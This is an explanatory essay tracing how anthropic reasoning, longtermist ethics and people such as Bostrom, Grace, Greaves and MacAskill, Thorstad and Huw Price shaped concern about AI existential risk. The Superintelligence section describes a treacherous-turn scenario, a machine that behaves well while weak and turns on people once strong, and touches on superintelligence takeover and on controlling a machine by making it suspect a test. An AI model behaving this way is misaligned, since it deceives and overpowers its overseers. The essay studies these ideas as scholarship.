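Katja Grace explained in 2010 why a hostile superintelligence is a bad candidate for the Great Filter. In *SIA says AI is no big threat* (SIA is the self-indication assumption), she argued that a machine that takes control from its makers and then reshapes the reachable universe to suit its goals has passed the entire filter. It may kill its makers, but it also reshapes the universe, which we don't see anybody doing. If civilisations regularly ended this way, machines would already have rebuilt our part of the universe.

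This makes it hard to use instrumental convergence and the absence of visible alien civilizations together as evidence that AI will kill us. The more confident we are that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources, the less a hostile machine can explain why the stars look untouched. Hostile AI could be the Great Filter only if it almost always destroyed its makers and then did nothing we could detect.

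Grace also argued that the silence makes an AI explosion in our own future less likely. We could cause one only if almost all of the filter lies behind us. The silence is evidence that the filter is large, so we should expect more of it both ahead of us and behind us.

The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation, greatly strengthens this. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable. On the first, we are the only civilisation that ever reaches our stage, and an AI explosion follows. On the second, a million civilisations reach our stage and something quiet stops them all. The assumption makes the first hypothesis a million times less likely than the second. This is not good news, because on the second hypothesis we still don't get far. Under the self-sampling assumption, the result depends on whether AIs belong to the reference class,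 as it does in the doomsday argument.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats Grace's point about unfriendly AI but also gives a reason to keep worrying about it. If a planet had only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life then had a one in ten chance of surviving an intelligence explosion, we would expect to see no sign of aliens, and AI would still be very likely to ruin us. Whether the absence of aliens is reassuring therefore depends on how improbable the early steps toward intelligent life were, which biologists don't know.

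Grace's wider conclusion, that much of the filter lies ahead of us, was gloomier. She had already argued for it using the self-indication assumption, and in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her honours thesis, she added that the self-sampling assumption and a third principle broadly agree. Her earlier argument persuaded Hanson, who wrote in *Very Bad News* that he had "drastically" raised his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve humanity's refuges. Refuges might save some people from a plague or a war, but they would do little against a machine that was using up the planet's matter.

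*SIA won't doom you* argues that her first version ignored time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and what we can infer from the silence depends on how long other civilisations have had to appear.

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) treated a future filter and an unfriendly AI as mutually exclusive dangers. Evidence for one then counts against the other, so he suggested that humanity should possibly be more optimistic. That may be right about the total risk, but it doesn't help us choose which danger to work on.

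### Simulated worlds

Bostrom's best-known use of anthropic reasoning also began in the 1997 essay, where he discussed the idea that our universe is a simulation run on a computer in another universe. He called the topic "very wild speculation" and could think of no good reason why anybody would run such a simulation. But he noticed that for every orderly world there are countless nearly identical ones with random faults, such as a table flying into the air in 1958. If the simulators had run all of them, we would almost certainly be living in a faulty one.

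By 2001 he had an argument that didn't depend on the simulators' motives. According to Bostrom, at least one of these is true:

- Civilisations like ours almost never reach a "posthuman" stage, with vastly greater powers and enormous computers.
- Almost none of those that reach it run large numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand reaches that stage, but that it runs a million such simulations, each with as many people as its real history had. Then there are a thousand simulated histories for every real one. Anyone who can't tell which kind they are in should be about 99.9 per cent confident that theirs is simulated. The calculation assumes that a simulated person can have experiences, which many philosophers deny.

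The simulation argument assumes less than the doomsday argument does. It compares only people whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it doesn't rely on our early birth rank or require anyone to decide whether chimpanzees or future machines belong in the reference class. It also makes the future look worse to anyone who is sure that we aren't simulated, who must then accept that humanity probably won't become posthuman or that posthumans hardly ever run simulations of people like us. Neither possibility specifically implies a hostile AI.

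Xu and Shulman (2021) challenged Grace's pessimism in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. They argued that the number of people in our situation, including simulated ones, would be highest if civilisations often colonised space and used the resources to run simulations, so the self-indication assumption gives no reason to expect a filter ahead of us. Their reply is reassuring only to people who don't mind being simulated, and Xu and Shulman didn't endorse the assumption themselves.

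### The list of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted the possible disasters into four kinds, and machines appear in all of them.

| Kind | What happens | How machines could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone, or somebody shuts down our simulation |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches a posthuman stage | Possibly, a limited superintelligence holds humanity back for ever |
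| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but realises very little of what would be desirable | A flawed superintelligence, an uploaded mind or a small group in control of the first superintelligence takes over |
| Whimper | What we value slowly disappears | Minds that copy themselves quickly outcompete those that spend resources on anything unproductive |

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of our simulation. He thought we were extremely unlikely to lose a conventional war, like those in films, against robots about as clever as ourselves.

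Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help design defences against nanotechnology. He also suggested that the slow disappearance of what we value might be avoidable only if a single agent held power at the highest level. He called this agent a "singleton" and gave a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples.

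Bostrom described two ways to estimate the overall probability of disaster. The direct method is to estimate the probability of each danger separately. The indirect method uses general features of the world and avoids guesses about particular technologies. He used observation selection effects in this second method, but he didn't learn much from them. He thought the lack of any sign of extraterrestrial life couldn't tell us very much while biologists knew so little about the early steps in the evolution of life. He thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory but shouldn't be applied to our actual case, because some of its conditions don't hold. The simulation argument made some bright futures less believable.

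After this discussion, he stated that it would be misguided to set the risk below 25 per cent, but he showed no calculation that leads from the discussion to that figure. He acknowledged basing his claim that the gravest dangers come from advanced civilisation itself on direct considerations, and he left open whether the indirect evidence supported it.

Bostrom relied most on the observation selection effect behind the anthropic shadow. Because only planets that escaped catastrophe have observers, he concluded that our survival so far gives us no reason to expect to keep surviving. Thomas's objection to the anthropic shadow applies here too. Bostrom himself wondered whether, if natural disasters were frequent, we should expect to be more primitive than we are, and he admitted that he couldn't answer without a solution to the reference class problem.

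### What reached *Superintelligence*

Around 2009, Bostrom was working on a large book about existential risks in general. According to Khatchadourian, he came to find many of the other dangers less compelling while the chapter on AI kept growing, and he eventually moved it into a separate file. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014).

The book's main argument is that once a machine can improve itself, it may pull so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can stop it. It would then become a singleton, and its goals would determine the future. By the orthogonality thesis, those goals may be nothing like ours, and by instrumental convergence, the machine would still want resources and try to stay in control. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom sometimes draws a comparison with gorillas, which are close relatives of ours but face extinction while we dominate the planet.

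In this version, everyone is at risk, and so is everything humanity might become. Bostrom didn't assign this a single probability. He advised finding out how to control such a machine before anyone builds one, because humans act first and may not get another chance.

The doomsday argument and the Great Filter play no part in this case, but three pieces of Bostrom's anthropic work seem to have reached the book. The clearest concerns how hard it is to build AI. One argument for expecting AI is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so clever engineers could too. Anthropic reasoning weakens this argument, because however rarely evolution succeeds, everyone who asks the question will come from a planet where it did. Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined this problem in the 2012 article *How Hard is AI?*, and Bostrom took it up again in the book.

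In a second, rather strange use, a new superintelligence might behave well because it suspects that it is in a simulation whose makers are testing it. Bostrom included this among the possible ways to control a machine, though its success would depend on what the machine believes about simulations.

Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning and his work on superintelligence also share a pattern of reasoning. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine with alien goals would have good reason to cooperate while it was weak and to turn on people only once it was strong enough to win. A long record of good behaviour would therefore prove little, because a safe machine and a patient dangerous one would both produce it. He had made a similar argument in 2002 about humanity's record of survival. Unlike a planet, a machine might deliberately appear safe, but in both cases he asked whether we would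 see the same reassuring evidence even if the danger were real. Studying the doomsday argument is good practice for asking that question, though it isn't necessary.

Critics mostly disputed the fast rise of a single machine. Khatchadourian writes that when AI researchers met at Asilomar in California around 2009 to discuss the long-term consequences of their work, most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. It was unclear whether a machine could become much cleverer through better software alone, without slowly learning from experience, or whether it could rewrite itself thoroughly without breaking down. These objections matter more to Bostrom's version of the worry about AI than to the general one. If several machines improve at a similar pace, one machine's alien goal need not decide everything, although people could still lose control to the group.

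### Which interest came first

Bostrom studied AI before he began his doctorate, so the dates don't support the idea that a puzzle about birth ranks first convinced him humanity was in danger and he then went looking for the cause. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists AI among the subjects of his first degree, which he took at Gothenburg between 1992 and 1994. In a poem he wrote in 1995, a brave general gallops after his army, hears a jet overhead and realises that he is obsolete. The *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a master's thesis in computational neuroscience in 1996, the year he began his doctorate in London.

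In 1996 Bostrom also joined the Extropians' mailing list, where people who hoped to transform humanity through technology discussed immortality, uploading and superintelligence. A year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists believe that we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limits. Khatchadourian describes Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, as a response to ideas he met when he became a transhumanist. Bostrom had little interest in doing conventional philosophy because he expected superintelligent minds to make it obsolete.

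Bostrom's early writing also suggests that he valued the doomsday argument because he already cared about the long-term future. In *Predictions from Philosophy*, he classed the argument as a topic within transhumanism, among the indirect considerations that might bear on the prospects of our species. When he recommended it to the Extropians in August 1998, he called it "probably the most important thing that has happened in philosophy for a long time" and added that every self-respecting transhumanist ought to have an opinion on it.

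Bostrom's later opinion of the doomsday argument is further evidence that it did not lead him to worry about AI. By 2002 he thought it was a mistake to apply the argument to our situation, and on the web page *Papers by Nick Bostrom* he calls it "inconclusive - although not for any trivial reason". His concern about AI grew during the years in which he relied on the argument less and less. The argument also could not have singled out AI from other dangers, and Grace's reasoning about the silent sky counts against AI in particular as the likely danger.

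Anthropic reasoning may still have changed what Bostrom worried about. The transhumanists he joined were mostly hopeful about superintelligence, and several years of work on an argument for early extinction could have made him less hopeful. The evidence for this is thin, because he had other reasons to think about extinction, including nanotechnology. Studying the doomsday argument may also have introduced him to these risks simply through Leslie's book, which contained both the argument and a long list of ways humanity might die. In 2002 Bostrom recommended its first two chapters for their discussion of the dangers.

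## The value of the future and the size of the stakes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". In 1984, killing the last 1 per cent would have meant about 50 million more deaths. But survivors could rebuild, civilisation was only a few thousand years old, and the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. If nobody survived, that future would be lost.

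Parfit's comparison was about nuclear war. Before it could make AI a leading concern, philosophers who accepted it also needed a way to measure the future that would be lost and a reason to think that AI might destroy it.

### Whether absent people are a loss

One reply to Parfit is that killing everyone alive would be terrible for them, but the absence of later generations would be bad for nobody, because people who never exist don't miss out on anything. Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

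Leslie thought such views were dangerous as well as mistaken, and he included several philosophical doctrines in his list of threats to humanity. One was the idea that only people who already exist, or are bound to exist, have moral claims on us. Another was negative utilitarianism, the view that we should reduce suffering and give little or no weight to happiness. Taken strictly, it implies that painless extinction would be better than survival, because any future generation will contain some misery. Leslie held that the existence of people with good lives is itself good, so their absence can be a loss even if nobody is there to suffer it.

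Many people believe that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, but that adding a person with a life not worth living makes it worse. In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen calls this the Axiological Asymmetry. It would clearly be wrong to conceive a child whose life would be nothing but agony. But if a possible person's misery counts against creating them, it's hard to see why a possible person's happiness should count for nothing.

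Parfit had a different objection to person-affecting views. Suppose a government decides to use up a country's natural resources. The policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two the people alive are not the people who would have lived otherwise. Their lives are poor but still worth living. They can't say the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing wrong with the policy. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

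The obvious alternative is to add up all the well-being there will ever be. This also has an unwelcome result. It implies that a large population of very happy people would be worse than some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. But Parfit's comparison doesn't require adding up well-being. He also counted the loss of everything humanity might still achieve, and a reader could care about the future of science or art without a view on how to sum happiness.

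### Putting a number on the future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, did add it up. He started with the cost of delay, because stars are already burning and nobody is using most of their energy. For the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, he assumed:

- 10¹³ stars
- enough computing power from each star's resources for 10⁴² operations per second
- 10¹⁷ operations per second to run one human mind

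Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in colonising the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that computers could have minds, Bostrom also gave a lower estimate, based on ten billion biological humans around each star, of more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

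Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes no more than about a billionth of the future, while an existential catastrophe wastes all or nearly all of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion. Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the loss from never expanding, although Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

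*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) turned the conclusion into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom intended it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from the better-known maximin rule, which recommends the action with the best worst case. The worst case includes extinction whatever we do, so following maximin would mean planning as though extinction were coming.

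The calculation behind maxipok is short:

*gain in expected value = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × value of the future without it*

Suppose Earth can support a billion people at a time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then have an expected gain of 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or 100 million lives. This calculation doesn't involve space travel or digital minds, but it assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would have existed anyway.

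### How AI came top

This arithmetic applies equally to any threat to the whole future, and Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), made the argument without relying on AI. Beckstead argued that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how our actions affect the path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. He reasoned that humanity may survive that long, so the expected value of the future is enormous. He also held that some of our actions could improve it by a fraction that isn't ridiculously small, and he considered a millionth large enough. Those improvements would then outweigh the other effects of our actions.

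The thesis relies on four main assumptions about value: how well history goes depends on how well each period goes, a period with good lives in it is better than an empty one, when a period occurs doesn't affect its value, and an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Beckstead's opening list of threats includes climate change, bioterrorism, nuclear war and "dangerous future technologies", but doesn't single out AI. He wasn't very confident in his conclusion, and claimed only that it could well be true and deserved more attention. But it led him to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was less important, compared with other causes, than he had believed, because it would have little effect on the far future.

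This was a small circle. Bostrom, Ord and Parfit all commented on Beckstead's work, and MacAskill read every chapter. Beckstead had joined the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, by the time Muehlhauser interviewed him in July 2013 for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013).

AI plays a much larger part in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021). Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argued that in the most important decisions we face, any option that is close to the best overall is close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They defined the far future as everything from about a century onwards.

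"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares several ways to spend $100 with buying bed nets against malaria, which save about 0.025 lives for that amount. It uses three estimates of how many people the future holds. The main estimate is 10²⁴, and the lowest, 10¹⁴, leaves out digital minds and space settlement.

| Lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
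| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Reducing AI risk is the only option that does better than bed nets in every column. Every row uses the same theory of value, so AI comes first because of what Greaves and MacAskill assumed about the probability of an AI catastrophe and the cost of reducing the risk. They took the chance of such a catastrophe this century to be 0.1 per cent, well below the 1 to 10 per cent that experts tended to give. They also estimated that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of these catastrophes. That spending would therefore reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which on the main estimate is worth 10¹⁹ lives, or a trillion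 lives for each $100.

The asteroid estimate is based on surveys of the sky. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill said that there was "no hard quantitative evidence" about cost-effectiveness, so the most impressive estimate has the weakest support. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent, spending $1 billion prevented only 0.001 per cent of such catastrophes, and 10¹⁴ people were to come, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill thought this combination of assumptions unreasonable. But whether it is depends on how AI systems are likely to behave and how well safety research works, and we can't learn either from a theory of value.

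### A different kind of disaster

If the harm is lost potential, humanity can suffer it without dying out. Everyone alive might survive one of the "shrieks" on Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks. Greaves and MacAskill described two disasters of this kind: a takeover by a superintelligence, and an authoritarian ruler who uses AI to dominate the world and make his ideology permanent. MacAskill later treated the second as one form of value lock-in.

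Replacement by machines need not be a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Beckstead similarly counted "any valuable successors we might have" among our descendants. If machines could be such successors, the loss of our species might matter less than what came after it, as long as the change didn't involve killing people.

Excessive caution could also be catastrophic. A permanent ban on AI might cause what Bostrom had called a "crunch", and so ruin the future it was meant to protect. A thousand-year ban would do almost no harm by comparison, provided nothing else destroyed humanity in the meantime.

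The emphasis on catastrophe may itself be too narrow. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued against maxipok using an imagined choice about world government. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If a future without it would be worth 100, its effects are:

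- lower risk of extinction: 0.01 × 100 = +1
- a worse future if humanity survives: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

Under maxipok, we should choose the world government, although it makes things worse overall by 4. Bostrom's defence, as MacAskill and Assadi reconstruct it, is that likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, partly because a good enough civilisation would keep improving until it was close to ideal. If so, a permanent loss of 5 per cent hardly ever happens. MacAskill and Assadi replied that a dictator could learn what is good and not care, and that different groups could divide up outer space and use their shares very differently. Their reply seems right about AI at least, because decisions about who controls powerful systems could make the future somewhat better or worse.

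### Whether the future is really so large

People who think that small reductions in existential risk are very valuable because the future could be enormous often also think that the world is very dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out in *High risk, low reward* that these two beliefs are in tension, because a species in constant danger is unlikely to last long.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same existential risk. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, a 64 per cent chance of surviving the next as well, and so on. These chances sum to 4, so the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. If we eliminated all of this century's risk and left later risks unchanged, the sum would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5, a gain of one century's worth of value.

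At a risk of 1 per cent per century the expected future is much longer, but removing this century's risk only increases it from 99 centuries to 100, which is the same gain. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* of a century, however high or low the risk is. That might still be worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount.

The model drastically changes the table above. Suppose ten billion people live in each century, and keep the assumption that $1 billion spent on AI reduces this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century, surviving this one gives an expected five centuries, counting this one, or 50 billion lives. Spending $100 on AI then saves about 0.05 lives, only twice as many as spending it on bed nets. If every century were as dangerous as Rees thought the twenty-first was, with even odds of survival, the same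 $100 would save 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than bed nets.

*Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes related criticisms that Thorstad made in another paper. One concerns calculations like Bostrom's, which estimate the value of reducing the total risk over the whole future by a tiny amount. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. An intervention that seems to change the total risk only slightly therefore requires extraordinary safety for ten million centuries. Thorstad also doubted that humanity would necessarily fill all the space available to it, since people might choose to have small families.

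Thorstad thought the best reply was the time of perils hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Bostrom had given reasons to expect something like this. Once humanity had many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet couldn't kill everyone. Fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee trouble. Thorstad found the hypothesis poorly supported. It also makes AI both one of the worst dangers of this century and a reason to expect safety afterwards.

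*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that we don't need to be confident about the time of perils. If there is a 1 per cent chance that risk falls almost to zero and 10²⁴ people then live, the expected number is at least 10²². The arithmetic is correct, and it answers the claim that high risk today makes the expected future small. But the huge expected number now comes entirely from a possibility that the person doing the calculation thinks is unlikely.

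### Long shots

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that the largest scenario to which someone gives any credence tends to dominate these calculations. A one in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total, so our beliefs about smaller futures make little difference to it.

Many people suspect that reasoning is mistaken if it lets a tiny chance determine what we do. Beckstead devoted two chapters to this problem. He used the term "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one.

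Imagine that you are certain to get something good. Somebody offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of something vastly better, and you accept. They keep offering exchanges, each of which reduces your chance by a thousandth of its current value and makes the prize vastly better. Every exchange looks sensible, so it's hard to say where the reasoning fails. But after 10,000 of them, you have about a one in 22,000 chance of winning and will almost certainly end up with nothing. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse a slightly smaller chance of a better prize, however much better it is.

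Beckstead admitted that he had no solution. He thought we should keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", since nobody had found a consistent set that did better. His advice doesn't specify how much of their money people should spend on long shots.

Another option is to put an upper limit on how valuable a future can be. Past some point, more happy people would add almost nothing, so a tiny chance of a gigantic population couldn't dominate. But MacAskill and Assadi pointed out that a similar limit on suffering seems implausible, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems much worse. A limit only on good would still lead to fanaticism, since even a minute chance of a vast hell could make human extinction desirable.

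The worry about long shots is weaker for AI than for some other causes. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe isn't tiny, and on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, even if there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, $100 spent on AI saves, in expectation, 4,000 times as many lives as $100 spent on bed nets. The worry applies more strongly to individuals, since on the same assumptions a person who gives $100 has about a one in a trillion chance of preventing the disaster. Whether that is troubling depends on whether one considers the donation alone or the billion dollars it is part of.

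### If only some people count

Someone who doesn't count the absence of future generations as a loss still has reasons to care about extinction. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but he thought it was broadly similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. On such a view, preventing extinction is very important but doesn't automatically outrank everything else.

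Greaves and MacAskill argued that the case for reducing AI risk, unlike the case for preventing asteroid impacts, need not depend on the claim that it is good to create happy people. A superintelligence that takes over might settle the stars and create a huge population, perhaps mostly of digital minds, so there could be many future lives to improve either way. The Asymmetry also supports concern about AI takeover, since it counts a future full of miserable minds as bad.

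This reply works only on some person-affecting views and for some AI disasters. The strictest person-affecting views rule out comparing outcomes in which different people exist, and an AI takeover would certainly change who exists. Greaves and MacAskill rejected those views as implausible, essentially because of the non-identity problem. The reply also fails if the AI kills everyone and fills space with machines that have no experiences, because nobody would exist to have a better or worse life.

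Bostrom noticed in 2003 that a person-affecting view also changes how long we should wait for advanced technology. If technology could extend lives enormously, people now alive have a lot to gain from it, but only if it arrives before they die. Someone who cares only about them has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that many people will die of old age while humanity waits.

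Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a book that if anyone builds superintelligent AI under present conditions, everyone will die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replied that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose annual risk of death is about 0.07 per cent, so they could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, building it increases life expectancy as long as

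(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

Waiting might make AI safer, so Bostrom also calculated how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The first row below uses the formula in his appendix. The other two rows apply the values of his 2003 paper to the same risk figures and assume that a year's delay wastes a billionth of the future.

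| What counts | Best time to wait | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining years of people now alive | 8 months | 19% |
| The whole future, with a 0.1% chance each year that something else destroys it | 29 years | 0.9% |
| The whole future, with no other danger | 160 years | about 1 in 100 million |

The AI's predicted behaviour is the same in all three rows. The advice changes from "wait 160 years" to "wait 8 months" because the rows differ in whose interests count and in how dangerous the world is during the wait.

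More elaborate versions of the model change the result less than one might expect. Caring less about distant years usually makes waiting more attractive, unless life after superintelligence would also be much better. Giving priority to the badly off favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom thought safety research would probably go fastest once researchers could study the finished system. He therefore recommended going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he meant moving quickly towards that system and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before using it fully.

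*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work, which Bostrom said in his LessWrong introduction to the paper "might never get done". He did not say that he had abandoned his earlier values. A comment on that post defends the person-affecting view as one component of a more complex ethics. The paper also says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, or never end.

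In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other readers objected to averaging life expectancy across people. Bostrom's model gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Few people would accept that plan, even if it slightly increased average life expectancy. Someone with a person-affecting view can also reject it, because they can care only about people who exist and still refuse to sacrifice most of them for the benefit of a few.

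## Huw Price, the philosophy of time and the Cambridge centre

Huw Price was 58 when he took up AI risk. Until then he had worked mainly on the direction of time and on how language relates to the world. He thought that machines would probably overtake us some day and that nobody had given a good reason to expect this to go well for us, which seemed to him enough to justify studying the problem. Unlike Bostrom's and MacAskill's case for worrying about AI, his doesn't depend on how much future people count, and in its first form it didn't include a probability of disaster.

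### A standpoint outside time

In *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point*, Price looked for a standpoint outside time. He wanted physicists to describe the world without bringing in the viewpoint of creatures who remember the past and plan for the future. The title refers to Archimedes, who is supposed to have said that he could move the Earth if he had somewhere to stand.

Price argued that the real puzzle about the direction of time is why the past was so orderly. Milk is usually said to spread through coffee because the molecules have vastly more mixed arrangements than unmixed ones, so the cup will almost certainly end up mixed. But counting arrangements doesn't involve a direction of time, so the same reasoning implies that the milk was already mixed an hour ago. Explaining the earlier order leads back to the unusually smooth state of the early universe. Price accused several eminent cosmologists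 of a double standard, because they explained the beginning of the universe with arguments that would apply equally well to its end.

This rests on the block universe, which the mathematics magazine Plus describes as a four-dimensional map of all places and times, with no special "now". Price thought even the order of cause and effect partly reflects our position. We make decisions about the future and take the past as given, so we describe causes as coming first.

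This has a consequence in quantum mechanics, where a measurement on one particle can seem to affect a distant partner instantly. Physicists who infer such action at a distance normally assume that a measurement can't influence the past. In 1977, as a mathematics student, Price heard a speaker make this assumption and wondered why nobody dropped it. On the alternative view, which is still a minority one, a measurement can affect the particle's earlier history. The influence can then run back to where the two particles met and forward to the partner, without anything travelling faster than light.

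His work on language was similar in spirit. Philosophers often ask what a word such as "probability" or "good" stands for. Price preferred to ask what people do with the word and why creatures like us would have come to use it. He called this subject naturalism, because it begins with the speakers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies this approach to AI systems that produce text, though Price developed it long before such systems existed.

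### A taxi to a conference dinner

In the taxi, Price asked Jaan Tallinn what he was working on, and Tallinn said he was trying to get people to take the dangers of AI more seriously. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer, each of which causes roughly a fifth or a quarter of deaths in Britain. Price already knew about the intelligence explosion, but had never met anybody who found it so pressing, let alone somebody with a career in software.

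*Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that Price and Tallinn were on their way to a conference dinner. The conference was almost certainly Setting Time Aright, a meeting about the nature of time that FQxI, the Foundational Questions Institute, held from 27 August to 1 September 2011. It began on a ship off Norway and continued in Copenhagen. Price was one of the organisers, and the FQxI schedule lists him on a panel about the universe on the first afternoon ashore. *FQXi Conference 2011* (2011), a physicist's blog post, lists Tallinn among those attending, along with several other people interested in AI. FQxI had worked with the planners of a similar event, so the guests came from more fields than usual. Tallinn also had a degree in theoretical physics, according to Edge.

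Price and Tallinn therefore met through the physics of time, though it had nothing to do with what Tallinn said. Their meeting in a shared taxi was somewhat less random than it sounds, because people who enjoyed large speculative questions about physics were evidently quite likely to meet people who worried about AI. Two of Price's fellow organisers, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, later founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn to work on the same dangers. Bousso, who later argued that thinking machines are unlikely to supplant us, spoke on a panel the day after Price.

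Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He admired Russell most for his work for nuclear disarmament, according to *A Fair Go*, a University of Cambridge profile written for Price's retirement. Price also knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, whose lectures he had enjoyed as a student. Rees had been warning for years that technology might threaten human survival. Price thought he could act as a catalyst between Rees and Tallinn, and arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge in February 2012. Price (2024) recalls in *Calling Attention to Elephants* that some staff at the centre hosting the lecture feared the topic was too "way out" for their series.

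The three agreed to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its website went up in June 2012. For some time the centre was little more than a network. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director, told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university simply gives money to a centre with famous people attached. The centre did not expect its first three postdoctoral researchers until the summer of 2015. That year Price led a successful bid for £10 million to set up a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

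### Three propositions

In his 2013 essay on the taxi ride, Price summed up his argument in three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are largely accidents of biology.
2. It is nevertheless what makes us who we are, and it accounts for our success.
3. Technology will probably let us get around the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

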